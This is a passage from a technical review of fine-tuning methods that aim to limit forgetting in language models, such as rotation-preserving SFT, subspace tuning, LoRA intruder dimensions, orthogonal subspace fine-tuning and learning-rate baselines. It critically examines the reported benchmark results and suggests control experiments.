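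RPSFT also had better ID results, with Pass@k leads of 2.3, 4.3 and 2.5 points. Each final RL checkpoint was chosen by its ID performance, so these scores are probably somewhat too high for every method. Seven AIME and AMC questions account for about 85% of the Pass@k lead for the larger Qwen model.

The larger Qwen model got worse at following instructions during RL, which the averages don't show. RL lowered its IFEval score from 58.3 to 54.1 when it followed RPSFT and from 54.5 to 52.8 when it followed plain SFT, so RPSFT's lead shrank from 3.8 points to 1.3. The model's OOD average still rose above its level before any training because RL improved its scores on the knowledge benchmarks. A developer who cares most about instruction following would overestimate RPSFT's benefit by looking only at the average.

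### Whether the models stayed closer to the original

In the paper's first check, the weights showed less rotation with RPSFT than with plain SFT in most layers of all three models. The paper reports these results only as curves, so readers cannot tell what OOD accuracy accompanied a given amount of rotation.

A second check uses hidden states, the vectors a model computes inside its layers as it reads a prompt. For each benchmark, *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* averages these vectors over all prompts and measures how far the average moved during fine-tuning. The averages for RPSFT usually stayed among the closest to the original model's. This measure is coarse because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. The paper's plots lose more detail by showing only two dimensions.

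Results on the smaller Qwen model give a reason to doubt that such drift measures forgetting. Dynamic fine-tuning, a rival method that changes how much each token counts in training, moved the model's hidden states the most. Yet it kept the highest OOD average, at 43.8, compared with 42.8 for RPSFT and 41.1 for plain SFT. Staying close to the original hidden states was evidently not necessary for keeping these abilities, though dynamic fine-tuning also learned less mathematics, so it is not clearly the better method.

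### Computing cost

RPSFT increased training time by 6%, from 156.3 GPU-hours for a plain SFT run to 165.7 on H200 processors. The throughput and duration imply about 307,000 training examples, or 12 passes over the data, so these figures must come from one of the Qwen models. The computation needed for the penalty depends on the size of the matrices, not the number of training tokens, so its share of training time should fall with larger batches and longer answers.

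Memory use is a greater drawback. Peak allocated memory rose 63%, from 32.4 to 52.7, presumably in gigabytes. The stored singular directions of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters take up only about 4 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so most of the increase is probably working memory for the penalty and its gradients. The total memory reserved by the training software rose only 8%, from 125.4 to 135.2, which just fits in an H200's 141 gigabytes.

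### Larger models and data other than mathematics

RPSFT's published tests cover models of up to 8 billion parameters and use only mathematics as training data. The main evidence beyond those limits comes from Subspace Tuning (SST), which Chavan and colleagues introduced in October 2026. None of them worked on RPSFT, although two have posts at Mila. SST projects Adam's final update, as the best variant in the half-billion-parameter test did, and normally protects 99% of each matrix's singular directions.

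They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a newer model that reasons at length before it answers, on science, finance, pathology and medicine. To measure forgetting, they averaged scores on graduate-level science, academic knowledge, school mathematics, programming and instruction following. These benchmarks partly overlap with RPSFT's, but plain SFT did far more damage here than in the RPSFT experiments. When models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters were trained on science, plain SFT lowered their scores by 30 to 40 points. With SST, the drop was smaller for larger models, and those with 8 billion parameters or more stayed within about 1% of their starting level. SST also reached higher accuracy on the new task at every size. A shorter set of runs with models of up to 32 billion parameters showed the same trend.

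The effect held with more data. Chavan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either 45,000 different science examples once or 9,000 examples five times. In both cases, the model trained with plain SFT moved steadily further from the original, while the one trained with SST kept its earlier abilities and continued to learn. SST also reduced changes that accuracy does not measure. When they trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, another reasoning model, on medical answers without any reasoning, plain SFT sharply shortened the model's reasoning, while SST kept its length close to the original.

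These effects are much larger than RPSFT's, but they don't show that the leading directions are the important ones. In a square matrix 4,096 wide, protecting 99% of the directions leaves only a 41 × 41 block free to change, or 0.01% of the coordinates. RPSFT at its default rank penalises only 3.5% of the coordinates. SST is therefore a test of restricting nearly the whole matrix. Showing that the choice of directions matters would require a control run in which an equally small block of random directions is left free and the model forgets more.

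The size of the baseline's loss is another reason for caution. Chavan and colleagues report that the model often stopped producing code that compiles or following the requested output format, so some of the lost points may reflect a changed answer style. Models also rarely learn a task better when almost none of their weights can change freely. This could mean that the unconstrained runs used too high a learning rate or went on too long. If so, a lower rate or a shorter run would have narrowed the gap.

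Keeping the protected directions fixed from the start gave the best retention but could limit learning, so Chavan and colleagues also tried recomputing the SVD from the current weights every 10 or 100 steps. With recomputing every 10 steps, Qwen3-8B matched the new-task accuracy of plain SFT but scored 3 to 5 points lower on earlier abilities than it did without recomputing.

A refresh can remove a direction's protection only if a free direction has grown past it in singular value, so the weakest protected directions lose it first. The strongest stay fixed unless a very large number of others overtake them. The results with refreshes are therefore consistent with the leading directions mattering most, but also with the benefit coming simply from allowing so little change at each step.

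### Replications

No outside group appears to have published a faithful replication of RPSFT by early October 2026. *TriCLE* (Gupta, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used a method of the same name to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, to classify aircraft. Its printed formula penalises every part of the weight change except the block between the top 64 singular directions, which is the reverse of RPSFT. Because that block is tiny, the penalty is close to an L2 anchor on the whole matrix. The method's ID accuracy was 8.75 points lower than plain SFT's, as one might expect from such a broad penalty. If the code follows the formula, this result is not evidence about RPSFT.

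## Low-rank adapters and sequences of tasks

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA instead of updating every weight, and some train one model on several tasks in a row. Researchers have linked forgetting to singular directions in both settings. They mostly measure retention, meaning how well a model keeps what it learned earlier. The card game tests a model under a changed rule, which these researchers rarely do.

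### New directions in LoRA models

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA often adds a strong new singular vector, which they call an intruder dimension, that resembles none of the old ones. They compare each of the ten leading singular vectors of a fine-tuned matrix with every singular vector of the pretrained matrix, and count it as an intruder if all the cosines fall below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.

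An intruder can be a mixture of the old singular vectors and still have low similarity to each of them. The singular vectors of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix form a complete basis, so any new direction is a mixture of them. An equal mixture of all 4,096 has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

The study covered LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned on code or mathematics, and RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on six classification tasks. The Llama models had intruders at LoRA ranks up to 256, but the mathematics model had none at rank 2,048. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, and the leading vectors afterward matched those from before training one to one. This conflicts with the results of Si and colleagues, who found nearly perpendicular vectors in Llama-3-8B.

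Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting in RoBERTa by the loss on a sample of pretraining text, and in Llama by the average score on three benchmarks of commonsense and science questions. Both measures test retention. When they varied the learning rate, the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.97 in RoBERTa and 0.59 in Llama. A higher learning rate also makes the whole update larger, which could increase both intruders and forgetting.

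Intruders cannot be the only cause of forgetting, because full fine-tuning usually forgot more than LoRA while producing almost none.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the singular value of the top intruder in each matrix. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, reducing it to 30% of its size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model trained to spot duplicate questions, reducing it to 70% also removed a third of the forgetting, without lowering accuracy. When they instead shrank a pretrained singular vector of similar strength, forgetting increased.

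That comparison is weaker than it looks because almost any theory would predict harm from shrinking a pretrained vector, which removes something the original model used. Shrinking an intruder mostly undoes part of the LoRA update, so a better control would undo an equally large, intruder-free part of that update. The experiment does show that the adapters changed the model more than their tasks required.

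### Predicting when an intruder appears

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculate how strong an adapter must be to create an intruder. They assume that the adapter's directions are random relative to the pretrained singular vectors. For a square matrix with p singular values σᵢ, the threshold is

θ̄ = 1/φ(z₀), where φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

and z₀ is slightly larger than the largest singular value. For a very large square matrix of random numbers, the threshold is about half the largest singular value. If a matrix instead has one singular value of 10 and thousands near 1, the threshold is close to 10.

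The critical scale is θ̄ divided by the largest singular value of the trained adapter. If θ̄ is 6 and that singular value is 4, an intruder should appear when the adapter is scaled to 1.5 times its trained strength.

Only θ̄ comes from the pretrained matrix. The adapter's strength depends on the data, the rank and the learning rate, so a full prediction needs either a trained adapter or a calibration constant from an earlier run.

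Xie and Alanwar scaled 18 adapters up and down and recorded when intruders appeared in each matrix. The models included Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices. Two simple comparisons make this less impressive:

- Guessing each adapter's median measured threshold for all its matrices did as well, at 83%, though it requires measuring the thresholds first.
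- Replacing θ̄ with the largest singular value achieved only 71%, but it ranked the matrices slightly better, with a correlation of 0.72 against 0.66.

The formula's main weakness is that a few very large singular values can push the threshold too high, because a new direction can enter the top ten without exceeding the largest value. Xie and Alanwar therefore combined the original threshold with one that ignores isolated large values, which raised the success rate to 98%. They chose this combination after seeing the results, but it also worked for 99.7% of matrices in six adapters that other people had trained.

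The link to forgetting is less certain. Xie and Alanwar measured retention by perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. Across 16 adapters, the scale at which perplexity reached 1.5 times its original value correlated at 0.86 with the median scale at which intruders appeared, using measured rather than predicted thresholds. Differences in weight size could also produce this correlation, because an adapter with larger weights would reach both points at a smaller scale even if intruders did no harm.

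In a second experiment, Xie and Alanwar strengthened the adapter either only in layers predicted to have intruders or only in the other layers, keeping the total size of the update equal. Mistral's perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they strengthened the predicted layers and to 39 when they strengthened the others. The gap was much smaller in Qwen and Llama, where strengthening the predicted layers did about 1.6 and 1.5 times as much damage, respectively, as strengthening the others.

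They then used the thresholds to limit the adapter's strength in Mistral, and compared this with simply halving the learning rate.

| Training | Rise in perplexity | School mathematics (GSM8K, %) | Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 4.71 | 64.6 | 53.4 |
| Strength limited using the theory | 1.77 | 66.0–68.4 | 57.8–58.5 |
| Half the learning rate | 1.12 | 68.8 | 59.0 |

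The untuned model scored 62.6% on HellaSwag. Halving the learning rate preserved at least as much of that score as the theory-based limit did, without any SVD. Reducing adapter strength uniformly also worked about as well as setting a separate limit for each layer. The theory may help a developer judge whether an adapter is too strong, but there is little evidence that the layer-by-layer calculation improves training.

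The theory does explain why full fine-tuning creates so few intruders. In Qwen and Llama, full fine-tuning spread the update over roughly 350 to 400 directions, and the strongest had less than 1% of the strength needed to create an intruder. LoRA instead concentrates its update in a few directions. *Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation* also attributes forgetting in models that learn a sequence of tasks to this concentration.

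Intruders are a different problem from changes among the dominant directions. When Xie and Alanwar added artificial updates along a matrix's leading singular directions, no intruders appeared at any strength, yet RPSFT would penalise such updates heavily. A single strong update in a random direction has only about 3.5% of its squared size in the block that RPSFT protects in Llama, so RPSFT would do little to stop an intruder.

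### Where the adapter starts

Two variants of LoRA initialize the adapter from the pretrained matrix's singular directions. PiSSA uses the dominant directions and freezes the rest, while MiLoRA uses the minor directions and freezes the dominant ones. MiLoRA follows the protection hypothesis more closely because its updates start away from the directions thought to hold general knowledge.

A starting point does not fix where training goes, however. Let G be the gradient for the full matrix and η the learning rate. After one step of plain gradient descent, the adapter BA becomes

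BA − η(GAᵀA + BBᵀG) + η²GAᵀBᵀG.

In MiLoRA, A initially takes only minor input directions, and B maps only to minor output directions. The term GAᵀA still takes only minor inputs but can map them to dominant outputs, while BBᵀG can map dominant inputs to minor outputs. In the four-block picture used to compare the protection methods, these mappings are blocks B and C, the ones that tilt the dominant subspace, so this tilt can begin at the first step. Block A, which RPSFT protects, initially changes only through the much smaller η² term.

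In *SDC-LoRA*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of drift during training, with updates that began in the minor directions gradually shifting towards the dominant ones. Their method scales down the part of the gradient in the dominant subspace and leaves the minor part unchanged. A scaling factor of 1 would leave training as it was, and a factor of 0 would amount to a hard projection.

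They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on mathematics and programming data. They report less forgetting on MMLU, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, and equal or better scores on GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test. The first three benchmarks measure abilities from earlier training, so the results on them are again evidence about retention.

Scaling down part of the gradient may also make the whole update smaller. The Mistral result shows how much a smaller update can achieve on its own, so the method must be compared with ordinary LoRA trained at a lower learning rate to the same task score. Adam could also reverse some of the scaling, as it did with the projected gradients in Chavan and colleagues' experiment.

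*OPLoRA* (Xiong and Xie, 2025) uses a stricter method, which projects the adapter away from the top k directions on both the input and output sides. This is the LoRA version of the two-sided projection that Jin and colleagues tried on the card game. A strong mixture of minor directions could still grow into an intruder, because protecting the dominant subspace does not limit the strength of what the adapter adds elsewhere.

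Researchers also disagree about which singular directions an adapter should start in. Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026), in *Least but not Last*, note that existing methods give inconsistent advice, and favour directions in the middle of the spectrum. Wi and Park, in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, report that models can reuse the dominant components while the minor ones need more adaptation, which supports starting in the minor directions. But they link forgetting to uncontrolled growth of the adapter's singular values, which depends on the adapter's strength as well as its position. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that PiSSA, which starts in the dominant directions, also produces intruder dimensions.

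### Rescaling the inputs instead of adding directions

*VeFA* (Wang, Gu and Huang, 2026) freezes the pretrained matrix W₀ and learns one scaling number for each input channel, instead of adding a separate low-rank matrix. The new matrix is W₀(I + Λ), where Λ is a diagonal matrix of these numbers. The numbers start at zero, so the model is initially unchanged.

Each column of the new matrix is a multiple of the corresponding column of W₀, so the new matrix's outputs stay within W₀'s column space, the set of outputs that W₀ can produce. If W₀ is square and has full rank, that set contains every possible output, so the restriction has no effect. Wang and colleagues therefore ignore the smallest singular values and define the space by the remaining leading directions.

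They also define an intruder differently, as a direction almost entirely outside this reduced space. VeFA produces none by that definition, but it could still produce one by the original definition, because a column of W₀ can be a mixture of many singular vectors. If the column's scaling number becomes large enough, that mixture could become one of the leading output directions without closely resembling any singular vector of W₀.

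Wang and colleagues support the method with a calculation for a linear model with squared-error loss. If Δ is the weight change, x is an input from the pretraining data and the pretrained weights are optimal for that data, the loss rises by the average of ‖Δx‖². They divide this increase into a part inside the old output space and a part outside it, and VeFA removes the outside part. However, an output error of a given size raises the loss by the same amount whether it is inside or outside the old space, so the calculation supports making small changes but gives no reason to prefer changes inside that space.

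The clearest results come from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on one of seven image datasets and tested its transfer to the others. With 16 training examples per class, LoRA lowered accuracy on the other datasets by an average of 4.5 points, compared with 0.1 for VeFA. VeFA was also slightly more accurate on the datasets used for training, averaging 89.5% against LoRA's 88.3%.

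The LoRA baseline may have overfitted. After training on Food101, a set of food photographs, it scored 84.0% on that dataset, below the untuned model's 85.2%. A shorter run or lower learning rate might have improved both its accuracy and its robustness.

The researchers merged RoBERTa adapters trained on several language tasks and tested the result on a task that none of the adapters had been trained on. In one version of this test, VeFA improved on the untuned model by an average of 18.8 points with RoBERTa-base and 20.0 with RoBERTa-large, while LoRA improved on it by 4.0 and 1.5. The test measures how well adapters combine and transfer, so it is only indirect evidence about forgetting. VeFA scored lower than LoRA on the individual tasks with RoBERTa-base, averaging 85.2 against 86.7, but it trained only 18,000 parameters, compared with about 300,000 for LoRA.

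In an ablation, Wang and colleagues projected LoRA's updates onto the old output space, which often recovered some of the lost accuracy on other tasks. The projection also makes the update smaller, so the recovery does not show that the removed directions were especially harmful. They also tested GPT-2, but only on the task it was fine-tuned on, so VeFA's effect on forgetting in text-generating models is unknown.

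### Learning tasks one after another

Harmful changes can accumulate when a model is fine-tuned on a sequence of tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next. They tested old tasks by retraining only the final classifier, which measures how useful the model's internal features still are. LoRA lost old abilities faster than full fine-tuning, although it usually forgets less after a single task. The lowest-rank adapters did worst and accumulated the most intruder dimensions.

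*Sculpting Subspaces* (Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced Orthogonal Subspace Fine-Tuning (OSFT) for fine-tuning on a sequence of tasks. Before each new task, OSFT computes the SVD of every weight matrix and protects the leading singular directions. It protects more of them in layers whose outputs resemble their inputs, on the theory that these layers pass on information that later layers need.

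The importance I of a layer is the average cosine similarity between its inputs and outputs on data from the previous task, rescaled so that the average layer has I = 1. With the default settings, the protected share of directions is 0.1 + 0.7I, so an average layer keeps 80% of its directions and a layer with I = 0.5 keeps 45%. The cosine requires inputs and outputs of the same dimension, so it does not apply directly to the feed-forward matrices, whose inputs and outputs differ in dimension.

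There is an important difference between the printed projection formula and the algorithm. The formula replaces the gradient G with

G − UₖUₖᵀGVₖVₖᵀ.

This formula removes only block A, which RPSFT also penalises. The algorithm instead freezes the leading singular components and trains the minor ones, projecting their gradients away from the protected directions, which is meant to confine changes to block D. With 80% of directions protected in a square matrix, the formula would leave 36% of the coordinates free, and the algorithm only 4%.

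After training on a sequence of 15 classification tasks, T5-Large had an average accuracy of 71.3% with OSFT and 7.4% with ordinary sequential fine-tuning. The strongest similar method, O-LoRA, which gives each task a new adapter and discourages it from overlapping with earlier ones, reached 69.6%. The gap between OSFT and O-LoRA came mostly from one of three task orders, in which OSFT led by 4.8 points. On a shorter sequence of five tasks, the two methods were almost equal, at 75.9% and 75.8%.

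TRACE, a harder benchmark, has eight tasks that include programming, mathematics and several languages. It measures forgetting by backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks from just after the model learned each one to the end of the sequence. The published scores for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat also let us calculate the average accuracy immediately after each task.

| Method | Accuracy just after learning (%, calculated) | Final accuracy (%) | Backward transfer (points) |
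|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 30.3 | 23.0 | −8.3 |
| LoRA | 30.7 | 9.2 | −24.6 |
| O-LoRA | 46.7 | 41.3 | −6.2 |
| OSFT | 54.6 | 48.4 | −7.1 |

OSFT had the best final accuracy because it learned the new tasks better. It forgot slightly more than O-LoRA did and only slightly less than full fine-tuning did. Yet Nayak and colleagues describe its forgetting as near-negligible across their benchmarks.

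Full fine-tuning is a poor baseline here. It averaged about 30% just after learning each task, whereas separate models, each trained on a single task, averaged 57.6%. Earlier tasks may have damaged its ability to learn, or the training settings may have been unsuitable. Because it learned less, it also had less to forget, so the similar backward-transfer scores do not show that protection was useless.

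Nayak and colleagues also tested abilities that the Llama model had before the sequence began.

| Benchmark | Before training (%) | After OSFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 46.6 | 47.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 40.2 | 34.2 |
| TyDiQA (questions in several languages) | 23.5 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 70.5 | 76.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.2 | 77.6 |

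The average score barely changed, but the model lost 70% of its score on school mathematics. Nayak and colleagues call this a known problem across methods and suggest adding worked reasoning to the training data. Their suggestion fits the view that the form of the training answers causes some forgetting, even when the weights are constrained. They don't report comparable scores for a model fine-tuned without OSFT, so it is unclear how much OSFT helped preserve the other abilities.

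Trying to keep adapters apart does not always help either. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with O-LoRA on a sequence of image-classification tasks. Forgetting was 13.5% with LoRA and 12.9% with O-LoRA, a difference well within chance (p = 0.73). The average angle between task subspaces was about 60 degrees with both methods, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether separating the subspaces further would reduce forgetting.

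### Rotating the weights on purpose

Orthogonal fine-tuning, developed in 2023 for image generators, does the opposite of rotation control. It multiplies a weight matrix W = UΣVᵀ by a trained orthogonal matrix R to give (RU)ΣVᵀ, which rotates the output directions but keeps the singular values and input directions the same. If rotation itself is harmful, this method should cause more forgetting than other updates of the same size.

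No available study appears to measure how much language models forget when fine-tuned this way. A fair test would have to match the size of the updates across methods, because even a modest rotation of the whole matrix is a large change. If R turns every output direction by 5 degrees, the weight change is 8.7% as large as the original matrix. The test could compare this method with one that changes only the singular values, by the same total amount, and train both models to the same task accuracy.

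Even then, the angles alone would not be enough to answer the question, because rotations in connected matrices can cancel, as Jin and colleagues showed. An experimenter would also need to measure how much the outputs of the connected layers had changed.

Si and colleagues designed SpecLoRA to alter the leading singular vectors. It outperformed LoRA on a set of language tasks, but they report only task accuracy, so the results don't show how it affects forgetting. The efficient version also departs from the design by rescaling a block in the first k rows and columns of the weight matrix, with k = 200 for language tasks. Those positions follow the order in which the model stores its neurons and have no special connection to the largest singular values.

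## What protection costs, and whether simpler methods do as well

In Xie and Alanwar's runs on Mistral, halving the learning rate preserved earlier abilities at least as well as a limit derived from singular values. RPSFT's penalty might also help only because it holds training back, in which case a developer could get the same result by training more gently. The best evidence on this comes from *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, which trains each of two models with different protected ranks.

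### Protecting more of the matrix

The sweep runs from k = 0 (plain SFT) to full rank, which the paper treats as an L2 anchor. The ID scores are averages over several answers per question, while the OOD scores use a single answer.

| Protected rank k | Llama-3.1-8B, ID | Llama-3.1-8B, OOD | Qwen2.5-7B, ID | Qwen2.5-7B, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 17.6 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 55.3 |
| 0 (plain SFT) | 25.7 | 41.6 | 37.8 | 51.1 |
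| 256 | 26.0 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 52.9 |
| 512 | 26.5 | 43.7 | 38.9 | 53.0 |
| 768 (default) | 26.0 | 45.2 | 39.2 | 53.2 |
| 2,048 | 24.0 | 43.0 | 38.4 | 54.6 |
| Full | 18.2 | 41.1 | 37.1 | 55.2 |

Llama's OOD score is highest at the middle ranks. Plain SFT on mathematics raises its OOD score slightly, so part of the weight change is useful outside mathematics. A moderate penalty can block some of the harmful change while allowing the useful part. A full-rank penalty blocks nearly all of the change, so the model ends up close to where it started.

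Plain SFT lowers Qwen's OOD score by 4 points from the untuned model's 55.3. The score rises back toward 55.3 as the penalty covers more of the weight matrix, up to full rank. This rise alone is not evidence for protecting the leading directions, because any method that stopped the model from changing would also bring the score back to 55.3.

The middle ranks are more informative. At k = 2,048, Qwen scores 3.5 points higher than plain SFT on the OOD benchmarks and 0.6 points higher on mathematics. A method that merely slowed training would normally lower the mathematics score while raising the OOD score, unless plain SFT had overtrained the model. Plain SFT may have done so here, since it lowered Qwen's score on Minerva Math, one of the six ID benchmarks, from 37.1 to 31.5. Slower training alone might therefore have improved both scores.

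Too much protection sharply reduces learning. At k = 2,048, which covers a quarter of the coordinates in a square Llama matrix, Llama keeps about 79% of the mathematics gain from plain SFT, but at full rank it keeps about 7%. Qwen gains 2.7 points in mathematics at the default rank and only 0.6 at full rank.

The OOD differences between neighbouring ranks are mostly noise. With one answer per question, each OOD average has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, and the four Llama scores from k = 256 to k = 2,048 all lie within 2.2 points of each other. Llama's lead over plain SFT at k = 768 also shrank from 3.6 points to 0.1 when the model answered each question four times. The paper has no four-answer scores for the other ranks, so the hump in Llama's curve could flatten too. The hump remains without the 70 MMLU-Pro questions, with Llama's OOD averages from k = 0 to full rank at 39.3, 41.3,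 41.8, 42.5, 40.7 and 39.9.

One row of the sweep appears to contain a copying error. At k = 512, Llama has the same mean accuracy (27.34) and Pass@k (49.26) on OlympiadBench as on Minerva Math. The other OlympiadBench scores fit a test of 675 questions, and no whole number of correct answers out of 675 gives 49.26%. Without OlympiadBench, Llama's ID average at k = 512 is only 0.2 points higher than at k = 768, so the sweep gives no reason to prefer either rank.

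### Choosing the rank

The best rank depends on the model and on what the developer wants. For Llama, k = 2,048 is worse than the default on both the mathematics and OOD averages. For Qwen, it lowers the mathematics average by 0.8 points and raises the OOD average by 1.4, which many developers would accept.

The paper's rule for choosing k does not capture this difference. It uses the squared gradient on OOD data and gives k = 768 for both models. Squaring removes the gradient's sign, so the rule measures how sensitive the OOD loss is to a group of directions but not whether training will raise or lower that loss, which is where Llama and Qwen seem to differ.

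A developer who has the OOD examples that the rule requires could instead train with two or three values of k and directly measure OOD accuracy, which is what the developer cares about, though this takes more computation.

The penalty strength λ is a second control, and the paper reports results only for λ = 1. A large block with a weak penalty might do as well as a small block with a strong one. Without runs that vary both, it is unclear whether k = 768 is a good choice in general or only at λ = 1.

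### Reweighting the training tokens

The paper compares RPSFT with two methods that change how much each part of the training data counts but don't constrain the weights. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) multiplies the loss on each token by p, the probability the model gives that token. *PriFT* (2026) writes this loss as −sg(p) log p, where sg means that training treats the multiplier as a constant. The gradient of −log p is −∇p/p, so multiplying by p leaves −∇p, and DFT in effect maximises the probability instead of its logarithm.

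This greatly reduces the influence of unfamiliar tokens. If p is a token's probability, the gradient with respect to its own score before the probabilities are computed has size 1 − p under SFT and p(1 − p) under DFT. The gradient for a token with a probability of 0.01 is therefore about twice as large as for one with a probability of 0.5 under SFT (0.99 against 0.5), but only one twenty-fifth as large under DFT (0.0099 against 0.25). A model trained with DFT should stay closer to its existing behavior but learn less from examples that are new to it.

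Importance-weighted SFT (IW) scales the training gradient by an importance-sampling ratio, which compares how probable the same answer is under two models. The table gives mean accuracy after SFT, with four answers per question on the OOD benchmarks.

| Model | ID, RPSFT | ID, DFT | ID, IW | OOD, RPSFT | OOD, DFT | OOD, IW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.0 | 19.7 | 25.8 | 43.4 | 41.2 | 42.2 |
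| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.9 | 25.9 | 26.6 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 41.6 |

DFT kept slightly more OOD accuracy than RPSFT on both Qwen models, but left both worse at mathematics than before training. Its OOD lead also depends on how accuracy is measured. RPSFT was ahead by 0.6 and 2.0 points with one answer per question, and by 3.4 and 4.8 points on OOD Pass@4. DFT probably trails on Pass@4 because it strengthens tokens that were already likely, which makes its four answers more alike.

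Llama's mathematics score under DFT is probably lower than the table shows. The paper gives 26.22 for both mean accuracy and Pass@4 on OlympiadBench, which is possible only if the model got all four answers right or all four wrong on every question. If the true mean was near the untuned model's 14.6, DFT barely improved Llama's score.

Models trained with IW learned about as much mathematics as those trained with plain SFT, or slightly more. Their OOD average was lower than plain SFT's on Llama and the larger Qwen model, but higher on the smaller Qwen model. IW took 16% more GPU time than plain SFT, compared with 6% more for RPSFT and 2% more for DFT. Of these three methods, RPSFT had the best overall results at the paper's settings. However, the paper used the same learning rate for every method, and DFT may need a different one because its gradients are much smaller.

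### The L2 anchor and LoRA as baselines

The L2 anchor is the most important baseline for the rotation hypothesis because it restrains the weights without singling out any direction. If it did as well as RPSFT, the SVD would be unnecessary. The full-rank runs in the sweep are meant to provide this comparison, but they apply the same λ = 1 to about 28 times as many coordinates in a square Llama matrix. At that setting the anchor stopped Llama from learning, as it would have in almost any model. The paper doesn't test a smaller λ, which would have let the model learn more and might have matched RPSFT.

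There is some reason to expect a uniform anchor to do worse even after tuning. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, found that a strong anchor kept every layer from fitting the new data, while a weak one gave too little protection. Their alternative, Selective Projection Decay, decides at each step which layers to hold back. For each layer it takes the displacement from the pretrained weights, θ − θ₀, and the current gradient g, and computes

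c = −g·(θ − θ₀).

If c is positive, moving the layer further in the direction it has already gone would still improve the fit to the data, so the method leaves the layer alone. If c is negative, moving back would improve the fit, so the method pulls the layer towards its pretrained weights. For example, if a layer is at distance 1.00 from its pretrained weights and the next step would take it to 1.02, the method returns it to 1.00 at the default strength and to 0.98 at twice that strength.

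Tian and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on one style of picture, such as photographs or sketches, and tested it on other styles. They report much better OOD accuracy than with the standard AdamW optimiser, and weights that stayed closer to the original. They also tested the method on a vision-language model, using nine sets of questions about images that differed from the training data. The evidence for text-only models is weaker, because they trained and tested the LLaMA models on the same eight kinds of commonsense question. Choosing layers by their gradients, as this method does, is still a plausible alternative to choosing directions by singular values, and it needs no SVD.

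LoRA is a weak baseline in the RPSFT paper for a different reason, an apparently low learning rate. The rank-32 adapter scored 18.9 in mathematics on Llama, barely above the untuned model's 17.6. The paper lists a learning rate of one millionth for all the methods it used at the SFT stage and gives no separate rate for LoRA. Developers usually train LoRA at rates around a hundred times higher. Adam changes each trained number by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so over Llama's 31,000 or so steps no entry of the matrix B could move much more than 0.02. The adapter then multiplies B by the small entries of A, so the full matrix changes even less.

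A low learning rate cannot fully explain LoRA's results on Qwen. LoRA lowered the OOD average from 55.3 to 48.6, below plain SFT, and the instruction-following score from 61.4 to 45.8. A model that had hardly trained should have stayed near its starting scores. The adapter may have disrupted the model's answer formatting before the model learned any mathematics, or the run may have used settings the paper does not list. Either way, these results do not show that a properly tuned adapter forgets more than RPSFT.

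### Stopping earlier and taking smaller steps

Stopping earlier is the simplest remedy, but it usually means learning less. In Jin and colleagues' unprotected card-game run, stopping at checkpoint 300 would have avoided the fall in OOD accuracy but left ID accuracy at about half its final level. Much of the damage can also occur early. Nearly half of the smaller Qwen model's eventual decline in instruction following occurred in the first quarter of a long run.

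A smaller learning rate works differently, because the model still trains on all the data. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025) reports that a smaller rate greatly reduces the loss of general abilities while the model learns the target task about as well. In the most detailed test, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, tool use and bar-exam questions. They measured retention as an average over nine kinds of earlier ability, including programming, mathematics and instruction following.

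In one comparison, two SFT runs had similar results on the new task, tool use. The run with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on the model's earlier abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is a single question, too small a difference to show that either run was better at the task. A developer who looked only at tool use would have chosen the run that forgot far more.

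The chemistry results show the same pattern. With the SFT settings that scored highest on chemistry, the model gained 2.2 points more than with the settings Joshi and colleagues chose for both learning and retention, but it lost another 7.1 points of earlier ability. Joshi and colleagues got the same main findings when they repeated the tests on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also reran a case from *Retaining by Doing* in which Llama-3.1-8B forgot heavily after SFT on academic questions. With a different learning rate and batch size, SFT taught the model more than it had with the original settings, matched RL on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting.

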